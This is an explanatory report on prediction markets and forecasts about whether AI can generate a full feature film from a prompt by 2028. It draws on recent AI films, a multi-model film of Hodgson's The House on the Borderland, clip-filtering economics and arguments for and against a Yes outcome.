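| June 2026 | 32% | 4,463 traders |

The probability fell from 38% in May 2025 to 26% in April 2026, as the deadline approached. If a good enough system had been equally likely to appear in any month, eleven months without one would have been enough to lower the probability to about 27%. Such a system is more likely to come late than early, so the effect of waiting was probably smaller, and the shutdown may account for some of the rest of the fall.

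The June figure comes from Accrue's *Markets by Scott Alexander*, which also shows that people had traded more than 12 million mana on the question. Even that much trading doesn't guarantee a good price. In a related market, a trader complained that Manifold had stopped lending people mana against their long-term bets, so the savviest traders avoided questions that would tie up their mana for years.

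### Worse films, earlier deadlines and better reviews

Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie* lowers the standard from the work of the best filmmakers to *The Room*, a famously bad film. The plot must be minimally coherent, and the whole film must not be too painful to watch. In September 2024 the market's probability was 68%, which a trader noted was almost twice the main market's.

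Any AI that can make a studio-quality film from a prompt can presumably make a bad one, so the two prices imply that if an AI reaches the level of *The Room* by 2028, it has a bit more than a 50% chance of reaching studio level too. One trader thought the prices should be much closer together, because the script isn't the hard part of a Marvel film.

A commenter described how to make a bad film with 2024 tools. Claude would write the script and split it into shots, and six other steps would add pictures, movement, dialogue, sound effects and music. It would take a couple of weeks and a few hundred dollars. Another trader answered that a person running the steps one by one wouldn't count, citing Alexander's terms and his clarifications for the main market.

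Manifold's *Will it be possible to generate a 1h+ movie from a book in 2025?* had more precise terms. A program had to turn the plain text of a story, without human intervention, into a film of at least an hour with substantial dialogue, consistent voices and some music. Most people in a Twitter poll had to find the film somewhat entertaining, and not because it was bad or because an AI had made it. Visual glitches were allowed if they weren't very annoying. In August 2025 the market's 19 traders put the chance at 20%, far below the 68% for a film of roughly similar quality, but this market had only a few months left.

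In March 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023) was July 2030. In October 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022), which is about streaming charts, was June 2029. Both forecasts were very spread out, with the middle half of the probability running from 2027 to 2035 for the acclaimed film and from 2027 to 2038 for the number-one film.

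| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | Approximate chance by the start of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to big-budget films (Alexander) | 2% | February 2023 | 2% |
| "Pretty good" studio-level film from a prompt | 38% | May 2025 | 38% |
| Film at the level of *The Room* from a prompt | 68% | September 2024 | 68% |
| Entertaining one-hour film from a book by the end of 2025 | 20% | August 2025 | – |
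| Critically acclaimed AI film | Median July 2030 | March 2025 | 29% |
| AI film tops a streaming chart | Median June 2029 | October 2025 | 35% |

The last two percentages are rough because they assume that the probability is spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median. They are close to the main market's price even though critics' praise and a chart position are harder to get than "pretty good", perhaps because those films may not have to come from a single prompt. Alexander wrote that Metaculus had "the same question" as his market, but a reader corrected him, saying that, as they understood it, the Metaculus version only required AI to produce all the sound and pictures, so people could write the script and edit the result.

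In March 2025, the forecast for the acclaimed film still had 4.4% of its probability on dates before 2024, even though the question was open. Some of its 100 forecasters had probably stopped updating their predictions.

### Films with AI in every frame

Feature-length AI films already exist if people are allowed to write, select and edit. The director Joe Russo predicted in April 2023 that a fully AI-generated film would appear within two years. Landymore noted in *Three Years Ago Today, “Avengers” Director Joe Russo Predicted* (2026) that nothing close to an AI blockbuster had appeared by April 2026, a year after that deadline. The next month, the company Higgsfield showed *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute AI action fantasy.

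Higgsfield published its working files, and the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 described them in *价值350万的“提示词”开源了* (2026). Fifteen people worked on the film. They prepared the characters and sets, spent 14 days generating the footage, and then had to edit and repair it, correct the colours and add sound. The project produced 115,451 files and had a budget of $500,000, most of which went on computing power for video.

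Some of the team's methods are familiar from the arguments over image generators. "A character stands in a room" leaves the model too many choices, so the team's prompts were more specific, such as a character standing beside a lamp and facing the door. That fixes the person, the space and the direction of the gaze. To make a film from one sentence, the AI would have to work out hundreds of instructions like this and keep them consistent from shot to shot.

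Other films also took a lot of labour. Dean (2026), in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, reports that Kévin Mendiboure spent 242 hours on a short. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film that opened in Los Angeles in December 2026, had human voices and a crew of about 31. Its director, Zack London, said the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year, according to bdnews24's *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026). The CBS News headline *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) is wrong about the film being first, because a Chinese film had opened nationwide in October.

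gen-ai.news' *China’s First Fully AI-Generated Film is Crashing and Burning* (2026) reports that the Chinese film had 10,000 screenings on its first day and sold few tickets. Poor sales are weak evidence about the market, since plenty of good films flop. *Odysseus: The Fall* is more relevant because one person, Ash Koosha, did nearly everything that AI didn't, including writing, directing and scoring it and lending the hero his likeness. According to gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026), it drew sharp criticism for falling well short of basic cinematic standards.

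Opinions of *Hell Grind* varied more. 爱范儿's reviewers thought it had everything a film should have, though it reminded them of a superhero show from their childhood. TechRadar, whose writer had just been to a screening, went further with the headline *The quality of AI movies is already good enough*. If Alexander ends up agreeing about the quality, the remaining obstacle will be that people still choose the shots.

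### One novel, twelve models

In July 2026 the owner of a small YouTube channel tried to hand over that work as well, for a film of William Hope Hodgson's horror novel *The House on the Borderland*. Claude Fable 5 planned the film and directed eleven other models from five companies, including its own developer. They included GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the detailed work, two of Google's Veo models for most of the video, a music generator, and a model that reviewed the results and reported back.

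The finished film lasts 6,454 seconds, or about an hour and 48 minutes. It uses 849 of the 6,358 clips that the models generated, or about 13%. The clips in the film average under eight seconds. The film's maker called it a failure by the standards of films in general, and good enough only by those of a small YouTube channel.

It is an imperfect test of making a film from a prompt, because the maker watched several cuts and typically sent back about 400 lines of complaints after each, which is more help than Alexander's terms seem to allow. But the maker also had a hobbyist's budget and mostly used cheaper versions of Veo, while the market would accept a system that a large company ran at enormous expense.

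Several of the film's faults were failures of composition. Veo regularly confused left and right, gave lines of dialogue to the wrong character, and included things it had been prompted to leave out. Misassigning a line is a binding error, like putting a top hat on the wrong head, with a voice in place of the hat. DALL-E 2 had also had trouble with negation in 2022. Viewers noticed another spatial error, in which characters admired a waterfall while looking away from it.

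The other faults had less to do with following a description. Fable's first plan ran for only 49 minutes, although its instructions were to make a feature film from a book of more than 50,000 words, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not flag the short length. Fable also packed too many events into eight-second shots, or wrote 30 seconds of narration for 40 seconds of footage. Veo did badly when a prompt contained too much or too little action for the length of the clip.

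One viewer found almost no continuity between cuts. Another saw a character drink from a bottle, drop it, and then eat the glass after it had turned into a cookie. Fable also did not keep to its instructions. It fixed the most common kinds of error on the maker's list and then treated the job as finished, so the same mistakes were still there on the third or fifth viewing.

Cost was a smaller problem. At ten cents a second, the price of Google's newer Gemini Omni Flash, the footage used in the film would have cost about $645, and all the footage generated would have cost $5,146. A hobbyist would find that expensive, but a studio could easily afford it.

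A viewer pointed to someone who makes 20-minute anime episodes with more human direction and gets much better results. That fits the view that human judgment is what's missing, but the choice of video model could also explain the difference. The anime maker uses Seedance 2, which the film's maker considered better and more expensive than Veo.

### Generating until it works

People who bet on Yes have long argued that a film doesn't require a generator that can produce two hours of video at once. In February 2024, Alexander described the "dumbest possible way" to make one. GPT-4 would write a plot, expand it into a 100-point outline and turn that into 100 scenes, and Sora would film each scene as a one-minute block. He admitted this wouldn't work yet but thought it needed incremental improvement rather than a grand breakthrough. A reader who had spent weeks trying to get a decent detective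 plot out of GPT-4 disagreed, because the model kept losing the causal links that make clues work.

The July film supports part of Alexander's argument. Fable could run the whole process, including debugging and hours of video generation, with little supervision. Short clips weren't the main obstacle either, since the process produced all 849 that the film needed. The bigger problem was that many clips were wrong and the models couldn't reliably identify which ones.

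Around the start of 2025, a trader on Manifold argued that even an unreliable generator could make a full film if a second AI threw out its failures. If one clip in 50 were good enough and each second of video cost ten cents, 50 tries at every part of a two-hour film would cost $36,000 (7,200 × 50 × $0.10), which plenty of companies could afford.

The weak point is the AI that checks the clips. If 20 of 1,000 clips are good, and the AI accepts all of them but also one in ten of the bad clips, it will accept 98 bad clips, and 83% of the film will be bad. Even if it accepts only one bad clip in a hundred, about a third of the film will be bad. Hu and colleagues found that checking even still pictures remains difficult for AI.

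Retrying also helps less when failures repeat, as they mostly did for GPT-Image-2.5. In the July project, shots that failed once were much more likely to fail again.

Better generators would ease both problems. If half the clips were good, the checker that lets through one bad clip in ten would produce a film in which only 9% of the clips were bad. So the chance of a Yes depends heavily on how fast video generators improve before 2028, and they improved quickly for a while. Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* cites the founder of the AI company Fal, who estimated that through mid-2025 about half of the top five video models lost their place within roughly 30 days.

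Traders disagree about whether growth in computing power will be enough to produce a full film from a prompt. One expected it to make models a thousand times more powerful by 2028, and argued that systems trained on long stretches of video games already retain objects that go out of view. A sceptic saw a barrel vanish within the first five seconds of the demonstration video for one of those systems.

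### FutureSearch and the case for No

In mid-2026, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, judged a Yes by 1 January 2028 "very unlikely". Its main reasons were that leading generators still made clips of one to 20 seconds, that existing AI feature films depended on thousands of generations and heavy human editing, and that reviewers had complained of nonsensical plots, jittery pictures and awkward dialogue. It saw some chance that a major lab would build a team of AI agents that could assemble a film from one prompt, and demonstrate it without releasing it.

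The evidence about human editing is the strongest of the three. Clip length matters less than FutureSearch suggests, because studio films also consist of short shots. FutureSearch was also stricter than the market in requiring continuity with no defects. If each of 849 clips has a 1% chance of a visible mistake, the film has about a one in 5,000 chance of being flawless. But it would contain eight or nine mistakes on average, and Alexander could easily still find it "pretty good".

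FutureSearch added that filmmakers want tools they can control, so companies have little commercial reason to build a system that makes a whole film on its own. Cecilia Shen, who runs an AI film studio, makes a similar point in *Can AI Make a Movie?* She says a model asked for a cinematic scene produces an average of the scenes in its training data, so nobody has chosen where the camera goes or why. Her studio sells the work of making those choices, which is a reason for some caution about her argument.

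OpenAI's retreat from video makes the commercial argument more convincing. Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* reported in late 2025 that Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let Sora's users make videos with more than 200 of its characters. A trading bot called Terminator2 wrote on Manifold that Disney had pulled out after Sora's shutdown. The bot put the chance of a Yes at 12% to 15%, reasoning that the company best placed to solve the problem had decided it wasn't worth the computing power. Other traders blamed the cost of running the app, and one had seen no sign that OpenAI was stopping its research on video. However, a lab that wanted to impress people would need only one good demonstration.

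Company leaders have been optimistic but vague. Cristóbal Valenzuela, the head of the video company Runway, said in late 2025 that 60 or 90 minutes with consistent characters and story "still isn't possible" but would be "soon". Google's Sundar Pichai talked about high-school students making feature-length AI films in the coming years, which could still involve much work by the students. The researcher Tianwei Yin was more specific, expecting systems to generate five minutes of video efficiently by 2026 and to reach an hour soon afterwards by combining existing technologies. The generators that FutureSearch listed in mid-2026 still produced clips of 20 seconds or less.

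The maker of the July film expects all its faults to be fixable by the end of 2027, just in time for Alexander's market. The maker also wrote that films that aren't obviously silly should be possible within two years, which could mean the middle of 2028. Such films could still fall far short of a studio production. Progress since January had been slower than expected, the maker wrote, because the leading labs had stopped competing over video.
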